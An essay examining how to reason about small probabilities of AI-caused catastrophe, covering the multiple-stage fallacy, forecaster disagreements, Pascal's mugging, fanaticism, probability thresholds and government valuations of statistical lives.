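A long story can seem more probable than it is. Someone who thinks each of six steps is 90% likely may think the conclusion is very likely too, when its probability is only 53%. Psychologists have found that people will even rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Writing out the steps is a good protection against this. Kaufman used this method to decide against cryonics. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* he defends it, arguing that it makes you think through each step and guards against the planning fallacy, our habit of expecting plans to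 go more smoothly than they do. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

Kaufman was replying to Yudkowsky, who had warned about the opposite mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's method then implied a chance of no more than 25% for the last two, while the prediction-market estimate was 75%. A low figure may have been reasonable in August, but if Trump got through four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and the probabilities for the last two should have been higher to reflect that. Yudkowsky argues in *The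 Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who fail to make this adjustment can push the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages.

Soares turned this into a rule of thumb. People who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so an argument with *n* steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and he found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell between them. He found a milder form of the problem in his own numbers, which gave 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for all six steps.

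Carlsmith had also tried the three-step version and got 65% × 35% × 20%, which is again about 5%, but this is a weak test because he chose the numbers to agree with his earlier ones. His better reply is that some arguments need many things to happen, and then multiplying their probabilities is right. An example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought the AI argument needs at least three separate claims: that the technology arrives, that keeping it under control is hard, and that we fail.

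Survival can also be estimated as a chain of conditions. Soares suggested that humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% yields a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith rightly objected that we might survive without meeting all three, though he admits that the same objection applies to his own premises. A list of alternatives can instead make its conclusion look too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent ways for AI to destroy us, each given a modest-sounding 10% probability, imply a 65% chance of disaster.

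The probability of each step is also uncertain. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thinks it more likely than not that the true figure is below 3%. To see why he thinks averages mislead, suppose that a disaster needs two things to happen, and that the true probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Each averages 50%, so the overall chance is 25%. But three times out of four, at least one of the true figures is 10%, and the true combined risk is then 9% or less. We may well live in one of those safer worlds, but a person who has to decide now doesn't know that and should still use 25%. Bates's point is a better argument for research into which world we live in than for using a low estimate today.

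### The same people, asked differently

The superforecasters' answers also depended on which questions they were asked. Multiplying their median probabilities for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their median answer for the probability that all six are true was 1%, five times as high. This doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent, because the forecaster with the median answer on one premise may not have the median answer on another. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying those gives 2.4%, though the later date accounts for some of the increase.

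The superforecasters' answers ranged from 0.2% to 2.4%, a much smaller difference than the nearly million-fold drop that Karger and his colleagues found when they gave people examples of rare events and asked for odds. The superforecasters had read a long report and argued about it, which may have made them harder to sway. Carlsmith's percentages may also have anchored them. Nobody seems to have tried the odds format on people who had studied the question this closely, and it would be a useful experiment.

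A long list of disasters may influence the people who answer. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that having to say when about sixty things would cause extinction felt "a bit like a push poll", a survey that tries to change your opinion while asking for it. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's framing lowers people's estimates instead. Carlsmith asks whether we avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland thinks people would give higher risk figures if they considered what it takes to reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

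Part of the difficulty is that the baseline risk has no clear definition for AI. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that you can estimate asteroid risk without considering human action, by asking how often asteroids hit the Earth, but without human action there would be no AI and so no risk from it. The risk "without safety work" is also hard to define, because some of that work, such as making systems do what customers want, is part of building a product. One forecaster may say 10% and another 1% because they are assuming different amounts of safety work.

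### What happened when the two sides talked

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023, in which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the "concerned" participants, who were all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

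The researchers asked both sides to find the questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap between them. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study. A participant in the earlier tournament had complained that his group barely argued, so those forecasters may not have engaged with each other. That doesn't explain why the two sides in this study still disagreed after spending weeks looking for the source of their disagreement.

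Matthews reported on the study for Vox, and Ethics and Psychology reprints part of his article. He thought the two sides differed about who has the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing in something as extraordinary as extinction, while the concerned participants thought others had to show that creating machines smarter than people would be safe. He concluded that the disagreement did not come from a lack of information or of exposure to the opposing view, since the study had given both sides plenty of each.

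This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the figures depend heavily on the outlook people start with. It is poor evidence for the Pascal objection, because 0.12%, or about one in 830, is not a tiny probability. The two groups also agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this finding. These outcomes are broader than extinction, and nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years. Still, these sceptics mostly doubted that the danger was close, and did not consider it far-fetched.

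### Does ignorance justify a low number?

When critics say the numbers are invented, people who worry about AI reply that not knowing how likely something is does not make it unlikely. A critic who says one in a million is therefore inventing a number too. Carey made a similar argument to Matthews in 2015.

To get a probability of one in a million from Carlsmith's six premises, a critic would have to average 10% on each. A critic who agrees that people can probably build such machines and will want to, and so accepts the superforecasters' answers to the first two premises, would have to average about 3.4% on the other four. That means being over 96% sure, on average, that each further step won't happen even though all the earlier ones have. A critic could believe that, but they would need good evidence about AI.

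A figure this low is even harder to defend if you are slightly unsure of your own argument. If you are 99% sure of reasoning that puts the risk at one in a million, and think there is a 1% chance that Carlsmith's original 5% was right, your overall probability is about 0.05%, or 500 times higher than one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves quote Bostrom's point that the chance of error in a risk assessment often matters more than the small probability it produces.

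Thorstad objects to this kind of move, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published in December 2025. Someone challenges a claim, and its defender offers no new evidence but says that it surely deserves a probability of at least 1%, which is enough when the stakes are high. Thorstad's example is the claim that all future people will spend their lives in ropes, with Christmas carols playing at them non-stop. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We could invent countless claims like it, and they can't all have a 1% chance, because most of them contradict one another. He concludes that a strong claim about the future starts with a tiny probability, and that only argument can raise it.

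Thorstad's main target is a package of claims about the far future, for instance that existential risk is 10% to 20% this century, and that it will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for a million years or more. He quotes Chappell as an example, but Chappell replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad had called the evidence for the package inconclusive in an earlier paper, and Chappell argued that an inconclusive case can still leave a probability high enough to matter, though he found the carols far less credible.

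Thorstad is right that ignorance is no reason to give every claim a probability of at least 1%. But a claim's starting probability should depend on how specific it is. The carols story is improbable because it picks out one bizarre future from a huge number of equally arbitrary ones. "Machines that outperform people at nearly everything will escape our control" leaves most of the details open, so it has far fewer alternatives. Carlsmith's version is somewhere in between, so his worry about describing one very specific future deserves more attention than it usually gets.

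So the reply from ignorance works against anyone who asserts, without further argument, that the risk is one in a million. It does not support an estimate of 10%, and it has little force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that governments need to know more than that the risk isn't minuscule. They don't offer an estimate of their own. They come closest when they discuss Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%.

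How good the estimates need to be depends on the policy. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Either is enough to justify safety tests and research, if these reduce the risk by a reasonable fraction. Halting AI development would cost far more, and a government could reasonably do it if the risk were 1% but refuse if it were 0.01%. For a decision like that, estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more are not good enough, and a Pascal-style appeal to the size of the loss can't replace better ones.

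The same uncertainty is also a problem for opponents of restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast such risks. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but thought they should also check that those policies work out well if the danger is high. In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This principle is about how governments should behave, not how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI companies are exposing everybody else to a risk without consent could use it to put the burden on the companies.

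## Is one person's chance of making a difference too small to act on?

Someone who accepts that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can still doubt that anything they do will make a difference. In Thornley's story about God's coin, the chance of hell is 50%, yet paying the stranger is foolish because the payment almost certainly won't change how the coin lands.

One reader complained that Thornley was attacking a straw man, because everyone the reader knew who didn't like donating to AI safety already thought the chance of improving the outcome was too low. Thornley replied that this was the probability he wanted people to argue about.

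### Four introductions from the president

Thornley thinks the chance is high enough to act on. He says the outcome is still very much undecided, and that you are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. You can influence them through a chain of people, so your chance of making a difference is far better than the stranger's one in a bajillion.

Although a path to powerful people exists, your influence may shrink with each step along it. Suppose you have a 1% chance of changing the next person's mind about something important, and each person along the chain has the same chance with the one after. After four steps, you have a one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸) chance of changing the president's mind. If there is also only a 1% chance that this decides whether humanity survives, your chance of making the difference is one in ten billion. With eight billion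 people alive, that amounts to saving 0.8 of a life in expectation, which is a lot for an afternoon of writing letters but little for a career. I made these percentages up, and someone who knows the right people could have a much better chance.

Another reader pointed out that the stranger in the alley can only help or do nothing, while people who work on AI safety might make things worse. The reader said most people in the field think some respected projects are raising the risk, but disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that you should count your chance of causing the catastrophe along with your chance of preventing it.

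The chance that your work causes extinction has to be subtracted from the chance that it prevents it. If your work has three chances in a hundred million of preventing extinction and two of causing it, the net benefit is one in a hundred million. If those numbers are reversed, the work increases the risk and is better left undone. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky worried that the Singularity Institute's work might do this.

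A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposed that an argument is a Pascal's mugging if it supports an action and its opposite equally well, whatever the probabilities. In one example, Cassie makes a hundred specific predictions that all come true, then predicts that her country will probably explode. The citizens can save it by all stamping the correct foot at once, but nobody knows whether stamping the left foot will save the country or destroy it. A politician who starts a Left Foot movement fails the test, even though the danger is very likely. Further research, such as asking Cassie about the right foot, might pass.

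The commenter thought work on AI safety would fail if human-level AI were extremely remote, because early research might speed up the technology or send the field in the wrong direction. That worry is weaker once companies are selling powerful systems, because researchers can test safety measures on them. They still can't test those measures on a machine much more capable than any they have.

### Wiblin's researcher

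In his 2015 reply to the Pascal's mugging charge, Wiblin put numbers on one person's chance. He offered them as something a person in the field might believe:

1. There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years.
2. There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
3. Five suitable people who start now and work on safety for the rest of their careers raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

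The team then has a 0.03% chance (10% × 0.3%) of making a superintelligence significantly safer, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. If success means saving everyone alive, each member's share comes to 480,000 lives in expectation. Wiblin didn't calculate that number himself, and he stressed that his case didn't need the "enormous and arbitrary value" that makes the mugger's offer so strange.

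He defended the third figure by saying that five people would have been a 20% increase in the effort at the time, which implies that only about 25 people were working on it. The field is much larger today. If it were a hundred times larger and each person's chance had fallen in proportion, that chance would be about one in 1.7 million, which is still equivalent to saving 4,800 lives in expectation.

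Wiblin compared the work to voting, joining the search for a malaria cure, and helping to contain an Ebola outbreak. A person doing any of these has a low chance of changing the final result, but nobody accuses them of falling for a Pascal's mugging. He thought it was completely reasonable to call his numbers too optimistic, to doubt whether the work helps or harms, or to say that it would be better to wait. He wanted critics to argue for these views instead of using that label.

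Some of these comparisons fit AI safety less well than others. One more person on an Ebola team can prevent a few infections even if the outbreak continues, whereas someone trying to prevent extinction may achieve nothing if the effort falls just short. A reader commenting on Thornley's post made a similar point about cancer research, which produces several meaningful advances a year. A cancer researcher has a decent chance of contributing to one and can usually tell whether they did, but both are harder in AI safety.

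Wiblin came close to this issue in a postscript, where he listed four possibilities: the safety problem might not exist, or it might be fairly easy, a close call or almost impossible to solve. One extra person is likely to matter only if it is a close call. Wiblin thought too little work had been done to tell which it was, and that this was no reason to assume one of the other three.

His estimate is also fragile. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* said that the worry about Pascal's mugging comes from tiny probabilities that are also highly uncertain, such as a product of five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five guesses err in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 170. Wiblin's estimate multiplies fewer guesses, but if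 it were 170 times too high, the true chance would be about one in three million instead of one in 17,000.

Cohen is more dismissive of the groups themselves. He writes that the people behind institutes that work on AI safety without building AI "act very important but have accomplished diddly". He points out that many worried researchers have instead gone to work on new AI systems with a strong focus on safety. He expects the best methods for catastrophic harms to be the same ones that deal with today's lesser harms.

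He gives no probability and no examples, and if Wiblin's 25 people were most of the field in 2015, a thin record from its early years isn't much evidence about what a larger field could do. His point about which groups to support is more useful to a donor, but someone who believes the race to build AI is the main danger will think the researchers he praises are adding to it. Cohen also says one can tell equally plausible stories in which AI brings utopia, so we should hurry, or in which safety research delays disaster by centuries, so we should do as much of it as possible, but the second story is an argument for the research.

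### What $1,000 buys

Most people who want to help will give money rather than change careers. Suppose, as an invented example, that spending $1 billion on safety would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%. A gift of $1,000 is a millionth of the total, so its share of the reduction is 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 lives saved in expectation, at $12.50 each.

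For comparison, *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites GiveWell's 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, prevented one young child's death per $3,710 on average. At that price, $1,000 saves about a quarter of a life, so the AI gift looks 300 times better. The two gifts would be equally good if the billion dollars cut the risk by one in 30,000 instead of one in 100.

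The philosopher Petra Kosonen uses a lower figure than that in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), which considers what follows if we ignore tiny probabilities. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk by at least one in 100,000. This deliberately cautious estimate assumes that the risk this century is only 0.1% and that the money removes a hundredth of it. If we count only people alive today, a $1,000 gift then saves 0.08 lives, and the same gift spent on bed nets saves three times as many. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the surveys available to her, the gift to AI safety saves four lives, about fifteen times as many as the nets. Choosing between these estimates is an ordinary judgment about value for money, and it could reasonably go either way.

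Some people are put off because a single gift will almost certainly achieve nothing. This is probably true of many small gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation as well, because it distributes bed nets in large batches. One effective altruist said that a $3,000 gift to the charity in 2014 had probably not caused any extra distribution, and that this wasn't a worry. Most gifts make no difference, but occasionally one leads to a whole extra batch.

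Malaria donors together save thousands of people in separate places, so as a group they can be sure of having helped. But the AI donors are all trying to prevent the same event, and in the invented example even the full billion dollars has a 99% chance of changing nothing. Yudkowsky's rule in 2013 was to look at the whole effort, and by that rule its 1% chance of making a difference is not tiny.

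### Seatbelts, elections and asteroids

The $1,000 donor's one-in-a-hundred-million chance of making a difference is roughly the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey, according to Secular Solstice, and it still makes sense to fasten your seatbelt. But fastening a seatbelt takes two seconds, and one reader asked Thornley how large your chance must be before you should devote your career to the problem rather than just take easy precautions.

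In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis gives examples of people who devote whole careers to small chances of preventing disaster. Astronomers search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, although he puts the chance of a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Engineers and inspectors work to make building collapses rarer, though each of them makes only a slight difference. He thinks existential safety could be similar, with many people each reducing the risk a little.

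He also discusses voting. The chance that your vote decides an election is roughly *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 100 million voters and *k* equal to 1, your chance is 10⁻⁸, the same as the donor's in the invented example. Voting can still be worthwhile as charity, because a better government benefits the whole population. Ignoring all probabilities below one in a million would rule out this reason for voting in any large election.

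Some people vote for other reasons, though. A reader commenting on Thornley's post argued that democracy works only if most people take part, so each voter helps maintain it even when their vote doesn't change the result. Another replied that single votes do change the totals, which slightly affect what politicians do. A $1,000 donation to prevent a single catastrophe has no obvious equivalent of either benefit.

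Lewis suggests, as a conservative limit, that nobody should worry about Pascal when the probability is above one in a million. He doesn't say that every smaller probability is a mugging, but he finds one in ten billion "reasonably pascalian" and allows that something different may apply at 10⁻⁶⁰.

A commenter on Lewis's post proposed judging a probability by the evidence for it instead of its size. The commenter would trust a calculation from astronomical data that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. They would not trust a number the mugger made up, which could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis replied that this was a fair consideration, but that he would rather reduce a doubtful estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then take the result at face value. Under either approach, an AI donor should be suspicious of an estimate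 like the one in the $1,000 example, because nobody has measured what a billion dollars of safety work achieves.

Another commenter described how to tell that an estimate hasn't fallen far enough. In their example, you hear that a disaster has a 1% chance, and a minute of counterarguments lowers your estimate to 0.1%. Another minute lowers it to 0.01%, and the sceptic has five more equally good arguments but no time to give them. It would be a mistake to multiply 0.01% by the stakes, because you already have good reason to expect that your estimate would fall further if you heard them.

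### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A blunter way to refuse the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), where he argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility are very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death.

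The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. The French mathematician Condorcet gave a similar reason for setting it at one in 144,768. Monton calls the threshold "subjective within reason", according to the *Summary* of Kosonen's paper. The table applies the two historical thresholds to the chances discussed so far.

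| | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Buffon's threshold | Condorcet's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole $1 billion in the invented example | 1 in 100 | counts | counts |
| One researcher, on Wiblin's figures | 1 in 17,000 | ignored | counts |
| $1 billion, on Kosonen's cautious figure | 1 in 100,000 | ignored | counts |
| One $1,000 gift in the invented example | 1 in 100 million | ignored | ignored |

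A critic can always ask why the threshold for ignoring a risk isn't ten times higher or lower. A worse problem, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* explains, is that describing a risk differently can move it across the threshold. A risk of one in 100 per century is the same as a risk of about one in 5.2 billion per minute. If the threshold is between those figures, you must act on the risk when you think about the century and ignore it when you think about the next minute.

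Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury, which is below Buffon's threshold. But if you do this once a day for 80 years, you have about a one-in-five chance of being injured. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude unlikely possibilities stop caring how unlikely or how bad they are. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would be indifferent between a one-in-20,000 chance of human extinction and a one-in-20-million chance, and wouldn't care whether the possible loss was one life or eight billion.

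The philosopher Pruss (2022) suggests applying the rule to policies instead of single decisions. If somebody offered you the same small chance of a gigantic benefit again and again through an eternal life, and you always refused because the chance was negligible, you would almost surely miss out on infinite value. A policy of accepting would almost surely succeed, so the rule would no longer exclude it. This also solves the road problem, since the risk from a lifetime of careless crossing is well above the threshold. It doesn't help the $1,000 donor much, because giving that amount every year for 40 years adds up to only four chances in ten million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would still ignore.

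Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a version called tail discounting, which they find somewhat more defensible but don't accept. You rank the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best, cut off a thin slice of probability at each end, such as the worst and best 1 in 10,000, and use those slices only to break ties. How finely you describe the outcomes no longer matters, because only their order counts. Kosonen argues that extinction would not fall in the slice at the bad end, because there is a real chance of futures worse than extinction, such as ones where suffering outweighs everything good.

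If extinction stays in the calculation, so does any change in its probability. A gift that lowers the risk from 5% to 4.999999% then counts in full, which supports giving to reduce AI risk. But the same reasoning supports handing your wallet to Thornley's stranger. The chance of hell in his story is 50%, so tail discounting doesn't exclude it, and a one-in-a-bajillion reduction in that chance for ten bajillion people is worth more than a wallet. Tail discounting therefore doesn't protect you from someone who claims a tiny influence over a probable outcome, even though it lets you ignore improbable ones.

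To refuse the stranger, you need a rule that ignores tiny probabilities of making a difference. The same rule leads to an objection to work on preventing extinction, which Kosonen calls the No Difference Argument. Kosonen uses an asteroid example to show what is wrong with it. Suppose we have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If, for illustration, there are 100,000 of them, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, launching them all stops it more than 99% of the time. But someone who applies Buffon's threshold to each defence separately will launch none of them.

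She concludes that it is plausible to ask whether everyone's efforts together have a real chance of success, and thinks that spending on AI safety passes that test. A commenter on the *Summary* asks why a person who cares only about outcomes should be interested in this collective probability, since you control only your own choice. One possible answer is that you should follow the rules that would work best if everyone followed them, but this doesn't convince the commenter. Another is that your decision is evidence of what people like you will decide. The commenter finds this plausible, but it would make enough difference only if your choice is correlated with those of similar agents across a vast multiverse. The commenter thinks it quite likely that we live in such a multiverse, so doesn't reject work on the far future.

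The objection is strong against a lone donor who reasons about what millions of strangers might do, but it has less force against a government or a foundation that can pay for the whole programme. One effective altruist used humanity's total resources to decide how small a chance is worth funding. Suppose the world spends $70 billion on existential risk over twenty years, enough for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of saving humanity, together they have about a 63% chance. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, all the grants together have only a one-in-100,000 chance of saving humanity.

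### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Every rule so far tries to limit how far a large payoff can make up for a small probability. Wilkinson defends having no such limit, a view philosophers call fanaticism. He defines it as the claim that, for any modest certain good and any probability above zero, there is a prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain good. His example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria, and the other does speculative physics research with a minute chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the far future. A fanatic would give to the physics charity even if that chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰.

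Wilkinson admits that his intuitive answer is "Surely not", but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

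The case for fanaticism is mainly that the alternatives are also hard to believe. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so it seems timid to refuse any of them. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

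A theory of how to compare gambles therefore has three options, none of them attractive:

- **Recklessness.** You accept every trade, and so give up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point you refuse to lower the probability slightly, however much larger the reward becomes.
- **Giving up transitivity.** You say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

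Bounded utility and tail discounting both make an agent timid. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with timidity using a machine that saves 1,000 people if a raffle ticket wins, which has a 10% chance. The first modification makes the machine save 10,000 people, except that 1% of the times it is triggered it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and never saves anyone when it malfunctions. Every step looked like a great improvement, but a timid theory may rank the final machine no higher than the original, because no number of extra lives can make up for the 0.1-percentage-point drop in the chance of saving anyone.

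Timidity can also make your choices depend on things you can't affect. If there is a limit on how good the world can be, then the more good there already is elsewhere, the less you can add. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might count for almost nothing because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

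The natural way to avoid this is to say that what happens in a distant galaxy never affects which of your options is better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this principle leads to a contradiction. He uses the coin game from the St. Petersburg paradox, with happy lives as prizes. Let *w* be the prize, which is 2, 4, 8 or more lives depending on when the coin first lands heads. Then toss a separate bonus coin, which affects lotteries X and Y but not W:

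| | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery W | *w* | *w* |
| Lottery X | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Lottery Y | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*w* | 2*w* |

Lottery X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, each one life fewer than W gives with the same probability. So W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. If the distant galaxy never affects the ranking, then running W both here and there must be better than running X here and Y there. But the bottom row shows that the two arrangements always produce the same number of lives.

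The principle fails as a general rule, and so does the argument for fanaticism that relied on it. But a restricted version of the principle can still support fanaticism. Russell says he doesn't know which side is right, and writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange".

Defenders of expected value sometimes avoid these puzzles by appealing to the long run. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that when we consider each choice as part of a larger series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows that this argument fails when success is very unlikely even over the whole series. In its dialogue "Pascal's Hell", Satan offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years. If it lands heads, he will create an astronomical number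 of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next toss. The Earth will last for 20 million tosses, and the chance of even one head is less than one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected value is so high, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

Long-run averages are a reason to act on a small chance only if there are enough chances for the average to show up. A pilot's precautions are among those taken on millions of flights, but if each gift has a 10⁻⁸ chance of success, the $1,000 donor would need to make about a hundred million gifts to expect one success. So the best case for the gift is either that other people are giving too or that expected value is the right guide even for a single choice.

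A fanatic also has trouble with everyday decisions. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a descendant of Pascal who meets a mugger in a pub. The mugger says that the local brewery also makes vaccines, that it needs £2 to pay its electricity bill, and that without its vaccine a plague will wipe out humanity. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) overall. Since ten quadrillion people might live in the future, buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to go extinct later anyway. That cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days by the mugger's count of 20,000 days in a life (he mistakenly says 200).

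The mugger then warns Pascal that everything he does from now on will be a mugging. Driving to one shop might lead to a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Shopping at the other, which uses bright orange packaging, might make some future leader slightly more impulsive. Pascal hopes these possibilities cancel out, but the mugger replies, much as Yudkowsky did in 2007, that even the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide the matter. Someone who relies on Thornley's chain of introductions has a version of this problem, because the chain also passes through the people they meet at the shops.

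Balfour's mugger has to count future generations for his argument to work. If only the eight billion people now alive are at stake, Pascal's one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them is worth eight millionths of a life. By GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life, spending the price of the pint on bed nets would do roughly a hundred times more good, so Pascal can refuse the mugger and still maximise expected value.

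## Does the case for reducing AI risk need astronomical stakes?

Pascal can refuse the mugger if he counts only people now alive. A government that also counts only people now alive may still find a small reduction in AI risk worth paying for, because it has far more to spend than Pascal and already pays for small reductions in the risk of death, for example by building safer roads.

### The value of a statistical life

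To decide how much safety is worth, economists look at what people pay for a slightly lower chance of dying. They can ask people directly, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they want for risky jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death this year by one in 10,000. On average this would save one life for a total of $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

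The current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. It was $9.1 million for 2012, and it rises with prices and incomes. A round $10 million makes the method easier to follow:

| Cut in each person's risk of death | Worth to one person | Worth to 330 million Americans |
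|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | $100,000 | $33 trillion |
| One in 1,000 | $10,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| One in a million | $10 | $3.3 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁶, the chance that Bostrom's mugger tells the truth | a ten-millionth of a cent | 33 cents |

With the official figure, a one-in-a-million cut is worth $14.20 a person, or about $4.7 billion.

This method caps the stakes at $3.3 quadrillion, the value of all 330 million American lives at $10 million each. If a policy reduced the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, the larger of Matthews's two figures, it would be worth about three cents to the whole country. But a one-in-a-million reduction, which many people would call tiny, would still justify spending up to $3.3 billion.

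The method is less reliable in the top row because it infers what people would pay from their choices about small risks. The $100,000 in that row is more than a year of average US output per person, so people would have to pay it out of many years of income.

A donor and a government can also reach different conclusions about the same project. On Kosonen's cautious estimate, a donor would do better to buy bed nets than to fund $1 billion of AI safety work. If the US government paid for the same work and counted only its own citizens, it would save 3,300 lives at about $300,000 each, far less than the $14.2 million it uses as the value of a life in transport policy.

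### What Shulman and Thornley calculated

The best-known version of this argument comes from Carl Shulman, who criticised Karnofsky's bell curve, and Elliott Thornley, who told the story about God's coin. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider a package of measures that they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then calculate as follows:

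1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that happens is at least 5/9. The package therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The government pays now and the benefit may come only at the end of the decade. Discounting by 7% a year, the highest official rate, reduces the value to $646 billion.

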